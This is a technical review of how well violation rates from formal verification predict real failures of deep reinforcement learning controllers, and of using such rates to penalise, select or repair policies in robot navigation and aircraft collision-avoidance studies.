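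Another problem with the 2021 claim is that a rate for single decisions cannot bound the chance of a violation over a whole run unless it accounts for the run's length. This matters because Corsi and his co-authors also phrase the claim in terms of a property failing "in a real execution". Suppose a policy has a violation rate of 5% and an encounter rate of 1%, so that the violation rate is an upper bound for a single step. Over 200 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is 87%.

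In the 2020 paper, Corsi and colleagues also treat the encounter rate as if it were a poor estimate of the violation rate. They ran the ACAS models in simulation, counted the property failures, and compared the safe rate with a formal verifier's. They describe safe rates from such tests as "very imprecise". However, a simulation measures how often the policy breaks the rule in the states it visits, which can differ greatly from the share of the box where it breaks the rule, even when both measurements are perfectly accurate.

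### From a bad decision to a collision

Whether a decision causes harm depends on what happens after it. A robot that turns toward an obstacle half a metre away has several steps in which to turn back. In the 2024 navigation study, most runs ended without a collision, even when they began near inputs where the policy itself commits a violation.

Harm can also occur without any violation. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker model controllers whose commands sometimes go wrong, such as when the hardware executes a "sticky" action twice. Suppose a robot moves forward 5 cm at a time and its rule forbids this when there is less than 5 cm of free space ahead. With 8 cm free, the rule allows the move. But if the command sticks, which happens 5% of the time, the second step takes the robot into the obstacle even though its policy obeyed the rule.

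A failure must therefore either follow a violation or happen without one, which gives a simple inequality:

*rollout failure rate ≤ share of runs with a violation + share of runs that fail without one*

Lowering the violation rate can reduce only the first term on the right, and only if it also reduces encounters. The second term covers hardware faults, people moving around, hazards that nobody wrote a property for, and small errors that build up slowly.

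Bacci and Parker directly bound the probability that a controller reaches a failure state within *k* steps. They define this probability recursively. It is 1 if the current state is a failure state, and 0 if it is not and no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the average probability over the possible next states with one step fewer, weighted by how likely each of those states is.

A continuous state space has infinitely many starting points, so their tool, MOSAIC, groups states into boxes. For each box, it computes which actions the network might choose and which boxes the system could reach next. If states in the same box have different outcomes, it assumes the worst one. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability for every starting point in the box. The 2021 paper claimed that the violation rate provides such a bound.

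This guarantee requires a complete model of the environment and of the faults that can occur. Bacci and Parker tested the method on balancing a pole and swinging a pendulum, where the physics is known. Designers seldom have such a model for a robot that will navigate unfamiliar buildings. A violation rate is easier to compute because it requires only the network and the property, but for the same reason it cannot predict failures by itself.

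### The aircraft comparison

The best evidence that violation rates track something like failures comes from the six equally rewarded aircraft policies in the 2021 paper. Besides violation rates, Corsi and colleagues estimated a collision rate for each policy and for a seventh model that satisfied all 15 original ACAS properties.

| Model | Violation rate | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|---|
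| acas_50 | about 50% | 14.21% |
| acas_40 | about 40% | 9.34% |
| acas_30 | about 30% | 8.22% |
| acas_20 | about 20% | 5.04% |
| acas_10 | about 10% | 3.71% |
| acas_05 | about 5% | 0.72% |
| acas_og (satisfies the 15 original properties) | not reported | 0.56% |

The six policies fall into the same order on both measures. If the measures were unrelated, this would happen once in 720 times. The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, which supports the paper's conclusion that violation rates are informative about safety.

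However, Corsi and colleagues' "collision rate" of 14.21% is the share of cases in which the policy's advisory was wrong, not the share of flights that crashed. They compared each policy's advisory with the correct one in Julian and Kochenderfer's published dataset of safety-critical aircraft positions, and did not simulate flights. Some wrong advisories might be harmless, such as a weak right turn where the dataset has a strong one, and others might lead to a crash unless a later advisory corrects them.

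Both columns thus measure single decisions. The comparison shows that a violation rate over a uniform box can agree with an error rate over a more realistic set of situations, but it does not test whether policies with lower violation rates complete more flights safely. The two measures also overlap, because the violation rates count turns toward a close intruder, and those turns will usually count as errors against the dataset too.

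Choosing six models spread over such a wide range also makes the correlation look stronger than it would be in an ordinary pool of candidates. Even among these six, the estimated collision rate falls unevenly, by only about an eighth when the violation rate drops from 40% to 30% but by four fifths when it drops from 10% to 5%. The table gives good reason to expect fewer errors from a policy with a violation rate of 5% than from one with a rate of 40%, but little basis for predicting how many fewer or for ranking policies with rates of 8% and 6%.

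Every violation rate in the table is 2.7 to 6.9 times the corresponding collision estimate. This fits the upper-bound claim but does not establish it, because the percentages have different denominators. In the last row, the model that met all 15 original properties still disagreed with the dataset in 0.56% of cases. Corsi and colleagues cite this as evidence that those properties do not guarantee collision avoidance.

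### What test runs can rule out

Running the policy measures failures directly, but estimating the rate of rare failures takes many runs. If a policy has a true failure rate of *f*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% with *n* = 10,000 gives *f* ≈ 0.03%. Seeing no failures in 10,000 runs therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the policy fails less than about three times in 10,000.

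Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, gave an early demonstration of how easily tests can miss rare failures. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would miss this failure about 91% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it even once requires more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the agent needed for training. The same reasoning applies to physical systems. In their example, a self-driving car company that can accept at most one crash in 100 million miles would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that its cars meet that limit.

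These figures also apply only to the conditions of the test. If a robot completes 10,000 runs in a simulated office with fixed furniture, the 0.03% bound does not apply to a corridor with people in it. A violation rate is not limited in this way because it does not depend on a particular layout, but for the same reason it cannot give the failure rate in a particular layout.

A designer can learn more from test runs by counting violations as well as collisions. A program can check every decision in a run against the property with very little computation, which gives the encounter rate directly. Violations are also usually more frequent than collisions. If one in five runs with a violation ends in a collision, counting the runs with violations gives at least five times as many events from the same tests.

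The designer should also count how often the rule applied. Ten thousand runs of 200 steps contain two million decisions, but a robot that spends nearly all its time in open space might have an obstacle close on its right in only 300 of them. Even if those 300 decisions were independent and none broke the rule, the policy could still break it up to about 1% of the time when an obstacle is there. The violation rate helps here because it covers the whole precondition, including situations that the test runs rarely reached.

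### Searching for rare failures

A tester can look for the starting conditions most likely to cause failure instead of running more ordinary episodes. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They then drew many possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

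The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, over five agents for each task. In the driving task, a failure is any collision between a simulated car and a wall.

| Task | Random testing | Rerunning starts that failed in training | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | – | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

With the predictor, finding a humanoid failure took six minutes on average, compared with 77 hours for random testing, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor. Rerunning starting conditions that had caused failures during training also worked much better than random testing for most agents, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent.

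If a tester picks the hardest starts, the share of failures will be far higher than in normal operation. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each result by how often its starting condition normally occurs, divided by how often the search picks it. If the search picks a start ten times as often as it normally occurs, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. This weight is a ratio of two densities. A similar ratio connects the violation rate to the encounter rate, so a designer who knew the state distribution could convert violation rates into encounter rates by weighting each violating sample.

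With this correction, the search needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For driving, the search needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing.

The method also works for choosing between policies, so it is a direct alternative to the violation rate. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank them. The search quickly found failures in the weaker agents, and the agent it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Unlike a ranking by violation rate, this ranking is based on failures in complete episodes and on the starting conditions the agent would normally face.

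The search depends on the final agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If the predictor assigns a low risk to a dangerous starting state, the search will rarely try it and will often underestimate the failure rate. In the 2024 study, the Jumping World agent's unsafe inputs shifted during a single training run, which is some reason to doubt that failures stay similar. A verifier that examines the final network does not depend on this similarity.

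*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents STARLA, a method that searches for unsafe states within a limited simulation budget. It uses evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter test episodes and keep the more promising ones. The thesis separates these faults from low reward because safety and reward can conflict. A car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn more reward. Zolfagharian also argues for monitoring agents after deployment, because no testing method can guarantee to find every violation.

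### Combining verification with search

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) use a formal method first and then falsification, a deliberate search for counterexamples. They group similar states from recorded runs of a policy and draw a graph of how the policy moves between the groups. A program called Storm then calculates from the graph whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without passing through an unsafe state.

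The graph can miss dangerous behaviour that the recordings do not contain. If Storm finds no violation, the method therefore starts new runs from the states with the highest estimated risk. When a state looks familiar, the method alters it to steer the run towards less explored states. The researchers ran both stages on every task to compare them. Storm found between five and eleven violating trajectories per task. With a limit of 100 episodes, the search from high-risk states found 94 violations in a maze task and 86 in a navigation task.

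Like the violation rate, these counts show that a policy has weaknesses but not how often these will cause failures in operation. A policy with 94 violations in 100 searches does not fail on 94% of ordinary runs, because the search picks risky starting states and may alter states into ones the policy would never reach. The method also records a violation whenever a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, whether or not a collision follows.

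Le and colleagues also guarantee that their method has at most a small, stated probability of missing an existing violation, but this guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The graph must contain every unsafe trajectory or flag its start as risky, the risk estimates must be accurate for every state and action, and the method must recognise unfamiliar states reliably. Recorded data cannot ensure the first of these, and the researchers cite missing transitions as their reason for adding a search. When they added a runtime guard to the policies, the formal check with Storm no longer found any violations, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task.

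### Weighting verification by expected use

Dong, Zhao and colleagues come closest to turning verification results into a failure rate for a particular use in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022). They borrow the operational profile from software engineering, where it describes how often users will make each kind of demand on a program. For a robot, they use a profile of the states in which it will start its task. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) had already combined operational profiles with verification evidence for classifiers.

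They divide the starting states into small cells and verify each one separately. A reachability tool computes a region that is certain to contain every path the robot could take from that cell, including paths that differ because of sensor noise. If the region touches an obstacle, the cell counts as unsafe. The estimated failure probability is then:

*failure probability = sum over cells of (chance of starting in the cell) × (chance of failure from the cell)*

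With a yes/no verifier, the last factor is 0 for a cell proved safe and 1 for any other cell. Suppose a robot starts in one cell 90% of the time, in another 9% and in a third 1%, and the verifier can prove only the first cell safe. The estimate is then 9% + 1% = 10%. A violation rate would weight all three cells equally and give 67%.

Using starting states also makes it easier to compare policies on realistic inputs. A policy affects which states it reaches later in a run, but not the state in which the operator switches it on. Designers can therefore apply the same profile of starting states to every candidate and use the environment model to determine what follows.

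Dong and colleagues tested the method on an underwater robot, a BlueROV2, that learned to dock in a cage in a water tank. Over 500 starting states, their method gave a more pessimistic result than ordinary simulated runs. This is expected, because a simulation follows one path from each start, while the verifier rejects the whole cell if any path in its region could hit the cage. Some of those paths may be impossible, because the computed region is larger than the true one. With the original reachability tool, the errors grew so fast that almost every starting cell appeared unsafe. The researchers' improved version gave tighter regions and cut the average computing time from 129 to 7 seconds.

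The robot's reliability was still low, which the researchers attribute to training that rewarded quick docking but not safety. They did not confirm the low reliability with real crashes. They started the physical robot only from states that the method had already classed as safe, since testing the others could have damaged it.

The profile in this experiment came from starting the robot at random positions in the tank. An operator at sea might start it from quite different positions, and a wrong profile can distort the result as much as uniform weighting does. A designer can check for this by recalculating the sum with several plausible profiles, without repeating the verification as long as the cells cover all the starts. A larger obstacle, which Bacci and Parker also face, is that the method needs a complete model of the robot and its surroundings. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and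 add that large problems remain difficult to compute.

Without such a model, a designer can still report violation rates alongside encounter and failure rates from the same test runs. If a policy has a high violation rate but almost no encounters, the next step is to examine the violating inputs to see whether a different building, a new starting position or a faulty sensor could bring the robot to them. A policy with a low violation rate but frequent encounters, such as policy B, needs fixing before deployment.

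## Can a violation rate replace the cost signal in safe reinforcement learning?

A violation rate can replace part of the cost signal by setting the size of the penalty that a policy receives for unsafe behaviour during training. In some experiments, policies trained this way collided less than policies that received a fixed penalty for every collision. But the most successful version still needs a collision signal to identify unsafe states. In one experiment, a violation penalty based only on hand-written properties led to about 35 times as many collisions as the fixed penalty.

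### Rewards, costs and limits

In constrained reinforcement learning, each step produces a reward *r* for progress on the task and a cost *c* for anything unsafe. The designer sets a limit *d* on the expected cost:

*maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d*

Here E is the average over runs, *t* is the step number, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count less.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a single score by putting a price, λ, on each unit of cost:

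*score = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)*

The algorithm trains the policy to increase this score and adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, but never goes below zero. For example, if the limit is 5, the policy's average cost is 12, and each adjustment is 0.01 times the difference, λ rises by 0.07. Once the average cost has dropped to 3, λ falls by 0.02 per adjustment. Lagrangian PPO (L-PPO), the algorithm from the colonoscopy study, combines this method with PPO.

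A simpler approach keeps the price fixed. The designer subtracts the same penalty from the reward for every unsafe event and sets no limit.

### Why a collision cost teaches slowly

Both approaches usually rely on an indicator cost, which is 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, so a robot that misses an obstacle by a centimetre has the same cost as one in the middle of an empty room.

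Constrained algorithms try to avoid collisions by training a second network, called a cost-value function, to predict how much cost will follow from each state. This network learns about danger only from runs in which something goes wrong. If a robot collides once in 1,000 steps, 100,000 steps contain just 100 non-zero costs, each from a collision. Marchesini and colleagues argue that relying on unsafe states for training conflicts with the aim of visiting few of them. They add that the learned predictions are often poor.

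The problem is less severe because neural networks generalise. One collision also changes the predicted cost of similar states, so the robot does not have to crash in each of them. In a simulator, collisions use only computing time. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a directly computed risk works better than a learned one.

### Subtracting a local violation rate

Marchesini and colleagues replace the indicator with an estimate of how often the policy would choose a forbidden action in situations like the current one. At each step of training, their method does the following:

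1. Check whether the current state lies inside the precondition of any safety property. If it does not, the penalty is zero.
2. Collect every property whose precondition contains the state.
3. Draw a fixed number of random inputs from each of these preconditions.
4. Run the policy network on all the samples and count those for which the forbidden action has the highest score.
5. Divide the count by the total number of samples and subtract the result from the reward.

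Suppose a robot has an obstacle 0.03 ahead, where the rule forbids driving forward. The method draws 100 inputs from the precondition, and the network would drive forward on 40 of them, so the penalty is 0.4. The robot takes no extra steps to obtain this figure, because the samples only pass through the network, which takes about a twentieth of a second.

The division in the last step can lower the penalty when another property applies, even though the robot has less room to move. If there is also an obstacle on the right, and the network would turn right on 10 of another 100 samples, the penalty falls from 0.4 to 50/200, or 0.25. Adding the two rates would avoid this.

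Hand-written properties do not cover every collision. On average, fewer than one of them applied to an unsafe state, so many unsafe events carried no penalty. The method therefore generates one more property when the robot gets into an unsafe state. Its precondition is a box of fixed size around that state, and it forbids the action that the robot took.

### Ten seeds in a robot arena

Marchesini and colleagues tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3 that had to reach random targets in a 4-by-4-metre arena. The policy received 11 laser readings and the distance and direction of the target. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target and a small reward for getting closer, minus a small penalty for each step.

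In the main experiments, the robot could drive through obstacles. Each contact counted as a collision but did not end the run, so a policy could gain reward by taking shortcuts through obstacles. The researchers trained four kinds of policy with ten random seeds each: PPO without a penalty, PPO with a fixed collision penalty, PPO with the violation penalty, and L-PPO. They set L-PPO's limit to the average cost of the policies with the fixed penalty.

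They then tested the best policy from each seed in a larger arena with fixed and moving obstacles, which none of the policies had trained in. The last column of the table can be derived from the other two.

| Method | Targets reached | Collisions | Collisions per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
| PPO, fixed collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
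| PPO, violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| L-PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

The violation penalty did better than the fixed penalty on both measures. With ten seeds per method, the gap in collisions is about 2.9 standard errors, and a gap that large would seldom happen by chance. The collision result is the best evidence for the method because it measures collisions in an unfamiliar arena instead of violations of the properties used in training.

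L-PPO had about as few collisions but reached only a third as many targets. However, that result is for a single limit, and a looser one might have given a better balance. In the colonoscopy study, by contrast, L-PPO reduced contact with the colon wall and still completed the task as often as ordinary PPO.

L-PPO also differs from the violation-penalised policies in having both a limit and an indicator cost. A designer could keep the limit but use the local violation rate as the cost. Comparing that version with ordinary L-PPO would show how much of the difference comes from the cost signal.

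The exact violation rates are much less conclusive than the collision counts. After training, the researchers used ProVe to compute these rates for the three navigation rules. The table shows the results for the arena with moving obstacles.

| Method | Front | Left | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0.24 ± 0.0 | 0.36 ± 0.0 | 0.40 ± 0.0 | 1.00 |
| PPO, fixed collision penalty | 0.32 ± 0.23 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.08 | 0.44 |
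| PPO, violation penalty | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.31 |
| L-PPO | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.18 ± 0.16 | 0.37 |

All three safety methods cut the rates for obstacles at the side, but the table does not show that the violation penalty was the best. Its rates are within one standard deviation of the fixed penalty's on all three rules. The same is true in the arena with fixed obstacles, where even the policies without a penalty are that close. None of the six differences between the two penalties exceeds 1.5 standard errors, so accounting for the number of seeds does not change this.

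### Wide boxes, narrow boxes and a drone

The violation penalty depends on the box the method samples from. Marchesini and colleagues got better policies from a box that allowed every target position than from a narrow one of fixed width. A robot that drives into a wall when the target is behind it will probably do so for other target positions too, and the wide box lets a single penalty reflect all of them. Even the narrow box did better than the fixed collision penalty, which suggests that the method can help designers who know little about the task.

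The researchers also trained a simulated drone in the Safe-DroneRun task, using only properties generated during training. Each property covered a box of width 0.05 around an unsafe state and forbade any action that rounded to the same value as the action that had led there. Across ten seeds, the violation penalty gave the best balance of reward and cost, while L-PPO had trouble staying below its cost limit of 20 and earned less reward.

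In the navigation task, the designer's knowledge of the robot could explain part of the advantage, because the hand-written rules describe where obstacles are dangerous before the robot has hit anything. The fixed penalty does not use that knowledge. The drone results make it unlikely that this difference explains the whole benefit.

### Collecting properties from collisions

*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement* (2023) removes hand-written properties from training. Its method, CROP, builds a property from the step before each collision. The precondition is a small box around the state at that step, and the postcondition forbids the action the robot took there.

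For an input with value *x*, the box covers the interval from *x* − ε to *x*. With ε = 0.05, a laser reading of 0.06 becomes the interval [0.01, 0.06]. The interval extends only towards smaller distances because if driving forward from a distance of 0.06 causes a collision, driving forward from 0.03 will too, but driving forward from 0.10 might not.

Many collisions resemble one another, so CROP merges similar properties that forbid the same action. It keeps two properties separate if, for at least one input, both of these conditions hold:

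- one of the two intervals lies entirely within a danger zone, such as [0, 0.09];
- the gap between the two intervals is larger than a threshold, which the researchers set to 0.1.

Suppose one collision happened with an obstacle straight ahead and open space on the left, where the left laser reading had the interval [0.95, 1]. Another happened with an obstacle on the left, where the same reading had the interval [0.04, 0.09]. CROP keeps these two properties separate because the second interval is in the danger zone and the gap between the intervals is 0.86. If two properties are similar, CROP replaces them with one box that runs from the lower minimum to the higher maximum on each input.

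Merging can add situations that neither collision involved. For example, combining [0.25, 0.30] with [0.65, 0.70] gives [0.25, 0.70], which also covers the values between 0.30 and 0.65. This does little harm if the dangerous obstacle is somewhere else, but CROP does not check that the forbidden action would cause a collision throughout the new box. It also deletes its properties at the start of each episode to keep the collection small, so each penalty reflects only recent collisions.

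In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the robot has 21 laser readings covering all directions, and the researchers again used ten seeds per method. These are the results in an arena that the policies had not seen:

| Method | Targets reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed collision penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| PPO, violation penalty with CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
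| PPO, violation penalty with hand-written properties | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| L-PPO | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

CROP has the best averages, but its lead over the fixed penalty is small. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors for collisions and less than one for targets.

The result in the third row is a serious problem for violation penalties. Policies trained with hand-written properties collided 84.9 times on average, compared with 2.4 for the simple collision penalty. The paper does not comment on this figure. One likely reason is that a robot gets no penalty for hitting an obstacle in a situation that no property covers, and in these arenas it can then drive through the obstacle. Marchesini and colleagues avoided this by generating a property for each unsafe event, but the policies in the third row had only the hand-written ones.

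The policies with hand-written properties collided far more often in operation than those with the fixed penalty, but their exact violation rates, summed over five rules, were lower both in the arena with moving obstacles (1.83 against 2.17) and in the one with fixed obstacles (1.89 against 2.58). A designer who relied on these rates would have preferred the policies that collided more.

### The 2025 extension

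Marzari and colleagues brought the sampling method and CROP together in a journal article in September 2025, and Marzari's thesis presents the work in detail. One addition is a guarantee on the accuracy of the estimated rate. To keep the error within *e* with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

*m ≥ (3/e²) × ln(2/δ)*

samples. For an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, this gives about 6,360. (Hoeffding's inequality gives the same assurance with about 1,060.) The guarantee covers the estimate of the penalty, not the behaviour of the policy. A policy can be dangerous even if the method measures its violation rate perfectly.

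The thesis also compares CROP with 15 hand-written properties, and with the same 15 plus one generated property per collision. CROP reached the most targets and ended with the fewest collisions, which again suggests that hand-written properties miss important cases.

Two further baselines, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) and Penalized PPO (P3O), also use cost signals. RCPO subtracts the cost from the reward, using a weight that it adjusts during training. P3O sets its penalty according to how far the estimated cost exceeds the limit. In the unfamiliar arena, RCPO reached 4.9 targets with 2.1 collisions, P3O reached 6.3 with 2.3, and CROP reached 8.8 with 1.8. The figures for CROP, the fixed penalty and L-PPO are identical to those published in 2023, so they are not a second measurement. The row for hand-written properties, which had 84.9 collisions, no longer appears.

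In the arena with fixed obstacles, CROP reduced collisions more slowly than the other methods at first and overtook them only later. This runs against the original argument for the method, since Marchesini and colleagues expected a violation penalty to reduce the number of unsafe states a robot visits while learning. Marzari explains that CROP has to encounter many kinds of unsafe behaviour before it has collected enough properties. This is similar to the complaint about indicator costs. CROP's advantage in this arena is in the finished policy, which is what matters if all the training takes place in simulation.

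Marzari and colleagues also tested CROP on three standard simulated tasks: SafetyBallRun, SafetyCarRun and a version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit. Over ten seeds, CROP had the best balance of reward and cost on all three, while L-PPO performed about as well as the fixed penalty. On a physical TurtleBot3, the L-PPO policy often turned too close to corners and hit them, while the CROP policy took longer routes around them. The thesis describes these runs and links to a video but does not give the number of collisions.

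The extra work increased PPO's training time by at most 30%, about as much as training a cost-value function does. The thesis acknowledges that the method works only with lists of numbers, such as laser readings. Changing the pixels of a camera image at random produces a noisy image rather than the view from a slightly different position, so a box around an image does not contain the related situations that the penalty needs.

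### A penalty that moves with the policy

Reinforcement learning theory normally assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, but a violation penalty also depends on the current policy. Early in training, a robot might receive a penalty of 0.8 for a decision because its network would make the same mistake on 80% of similar inputs. Later, the same decision in the same state might receive a penalty of 0.1. The algorithm's earlier predictions of future reward are then out of date.

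To address the shifting penalty, Marzari and colleagues added the policy's action probabilities and the training step to the network's inputs, so that the algorithm could tell different stages of training apart. This slowed learning, and they removed the extra inputs. The remedy was not worthwhile within the training time they allowed, but the shifting penalty could still be harmful. PPO may tolerate it because it collects new data after every few updates and changes the policy only a little each time.

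The shrinking penalty may also make it worthwhile for the robot to take a short cut through the edge of an obstacle. A fixed penalty of 1 for each collision equals the reward for reaching a target. With CROP, the penalty is only the share of nearby inputs on which the policy would repeat the mistake, so if that share is 5%, the penalty is 0.05.

This leniency makes sense for collisions caused by the randomness in PPO's action choices during training, when the policy sometimes hits an obstacle even though its preferred action was safe. A low penalty then reflects that the policy has mostly learned the right behaviour. But the penalty is too low for a mistake that the finished policy still makes, because the damage from a collision does not depend on what the robot would have done a few centimetres away. A designer could guard against this by giving every collision a fixed penalty and adding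 the violation rate to it.

### A count has no useful gradient

Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights in whatever direction improves the result. A violation count gives no such direction. If the network scores "forward" at 3.0 and "left" at 2.0 for a sampled input, a tiny change to the weights still leaves "forward" ahead, so the count stays the same.

PPO can use the penalty anyway, because it does not require the derivative of the reward with respect to the weights. It compares the total reward that followed an action with a predicted total, and makes the action more likely if the actual total was higher and less likely if it was lower.

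But this only indirectly corrects the mistakes that the samples reveal. Suppose the robot is close to an obstacle and correctly turns left, while its network would drive forward on 30% of the inputs in the box. The robot receives a penalty of 0.3 even though it acted correctly. Once PPO has learned to expect this penalty, the penalty no longer counts against turning left and mainly discourages the robot from entering such situations at all. That may be useful for a robot that behaves badly near obstacles, but it could also teach a robot to avoid narrow gaps it might have learned to pass through safely. CROP is less prone to this problem because its penalty follows a collision and so applies to the action that caused it.

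A more direct method would replace the count with the average probability that the policy assigns to the forbidden action. If the probabilities for three sampled inputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forbidden action is the most likely one only for the first, the count gives a rate of 1/3. The average probability is 0.37, and small changes to the weights can lower the probability at all three inputs. Training could then correct the network's decisions throughout the box without waiting for the robot to go there. The thesis defines its penalty as such an average over the policy's random choices, but its algorithm counts only the highest-scoring actions.

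### Scoring a policy on what it was trained to do

Some of the reported safety gains are lower violation rates on the training properties, which are weak evidence, as noted earlier. In the thesis, CROP's violation rate in the arena with fixed obstacles is 4.5 percentage points lower than the fixed penalty's, which Marzari converts into "1350 fewer collisions". That figure is 4.5% of the 30,000 random inputs that the researchers passed through the network (10,000 for each of three properties), and it involves no actual collisions. The 2023 CROP paper makes the same conversion and reports up to 11,740 fewer collisions.

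Marzari addresses the circularity by verifying the final policies on three hand-written properties that CROP did not use in training. In the arena with fixed obstacles, CROP had a mean violation rate of 1.01%, compared with 1.08% for L-PPO, 1.10% for P3O, 1.14% for RCPO and 2.93% for the fixed penalty. Marzari reports these rates for the best policy from each method, without a measure of spread, so the first four are too close to rank. On the rule about obstacles on the right, CROP's rate was 1.81%, while those of L-PPO, RCPO and P3O were all below 1%. Marzari found that the L-PPO policy obeyed that rule by not moving.

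The check is also not fully independent, because Marzari used properties that CROP had collected to narrow the three preconditions. The test therefore concentrates on the kinds of situation that CROP learned from. The narrowing also explains why these rates are a few per cent at most, whereas the 2023 paper reported rates that summed to about 2 over five rules.

Collisions in new arenas are the better test of the method, but they support it less strongly. The violation penalty clearly beat the fixed penalty in the first study, CROP had a slight lead in the second, and the penalty with only hand-written properties failed badly. All of these studies come from overlapping groups of authors. A test by other researchers would be especially useful if it changed one thing at a time, for example by having the same collisions trigger either a fixed penalty of 1 or a penalty based on the violation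 rate.

### Selecting policies instead of penalising them

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used violation rates during training without putting them in the reward. Their method, Safety-Oriented Search (SOS), runs alongside an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. At regular intervals, it makes several copies of the current policy and slightly changes their weights at random. It then tests the copies and keeps those that earn at least as much reward as the original with no more cost. The copy with the lowest violation rate replaces the original, unless the original has the lowest rate.

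SOS stores the unsafe states that the policy has visited and calculates how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs in those states. It then makes smaller random changes to the more influential weights, so the copies try somewhat different actions near danger without losing the policy's existing skills. When the researchers used plain random noise instead, the copies often behaved very differently from the original, and usually worse.

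This approach avoids two of the objections to the penalty. The reward stays the same throughout training, and selection only requires ranking the copies, so it doesn't matter that a count has no gradient. However, the approach requires a simulator for testing the copies.

On Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, SOS earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO and ended with costs close to those of L-PPO. It increased training time by about 4%. Agents trained with L-PPO often kept costs low by standing still or driving in circles.

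The researchers also ran SOS without the violation rate, choosing the copy with the lowest cost instead. This version still outperformed the baselines, so much of the improvement comes from the search itself. Adding the violation rate gave higher reward and lower cost from early in training.

Three hand-written properties covered 98.7% of the unsafe states in these tasks, a far larger share than hand-written properties covered in the TurtleBot arenas. Before training with a violation rate, a designer can measure this share by recording the unsafe states in a trial run and counting how many lie inside a precondition. If the share is low, the designer needs to improve the properties or give the method a way to generate its own.

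### No guarantee at the end

Neither a penalty nor a cost limit guarantees that the finished policy is safe. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method and about constrained reinforcement learning in general, where the theory relies on conditions that neural networks do not meet. Their final policies still broke the rule about obstacles ahead on more than a fifth of the inputs in the precondition. CROP's mean violation rate was much lower, at 1.01% on a narrower set of inputs, but a critical property needs an UNSAT verdict, which means that no input violates it.

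The robot is not safe while it learns, either. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that reinforcement learning has to take unsafe actions, especially while it explores. They review shielding, which blocks unsafe actions while the robot runs and can provide provable safety during and after training. Marchesini and colleagues object that computing a shield in advance becomes infeasible in complex tasks, and that most work on shields for deep reinforcement learning uses simple grid worlds. Violation penalties are easier to apply to a robot with many sensor readings, but training has to happen in a simulator or another setting where collisions do no harm.

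## Can unsafe regions be used to retrain, repair or guard a policy?

Designers can use unsafe regions to retrain, repair or guard a policy, but they first need to know where the regions are. A violation rate gives only their total size. A robot that breaks a rule on 5% of the relevant inputs may fail only in narrow corridors, which one extra rule could deal with, or in thousands of unrelated spots, too scattered for one rule to cover. To tell these cases apart, a designer needs an enumeration, which lists the boxes of inputs where the policy is safe or unsafe.

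### Listing the regions

ProVe, the 2021 tool, produces such a list while it computes the violation rate, but exact analysis can take hours. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, propose a faster tool based on sampling, called ε-ProVe. It starts with the whole precondition as a single box and proceeds as follows:

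1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from the box and run the network on them.
2. If the network obeys the rule on all of them, list the box as safe. If it breaks the rule on all of them, list the box as unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in half and repeat the test on each half.
4. Stop cutting at a minimum box size, ε, and leave any mixed boxes of that size undecided.

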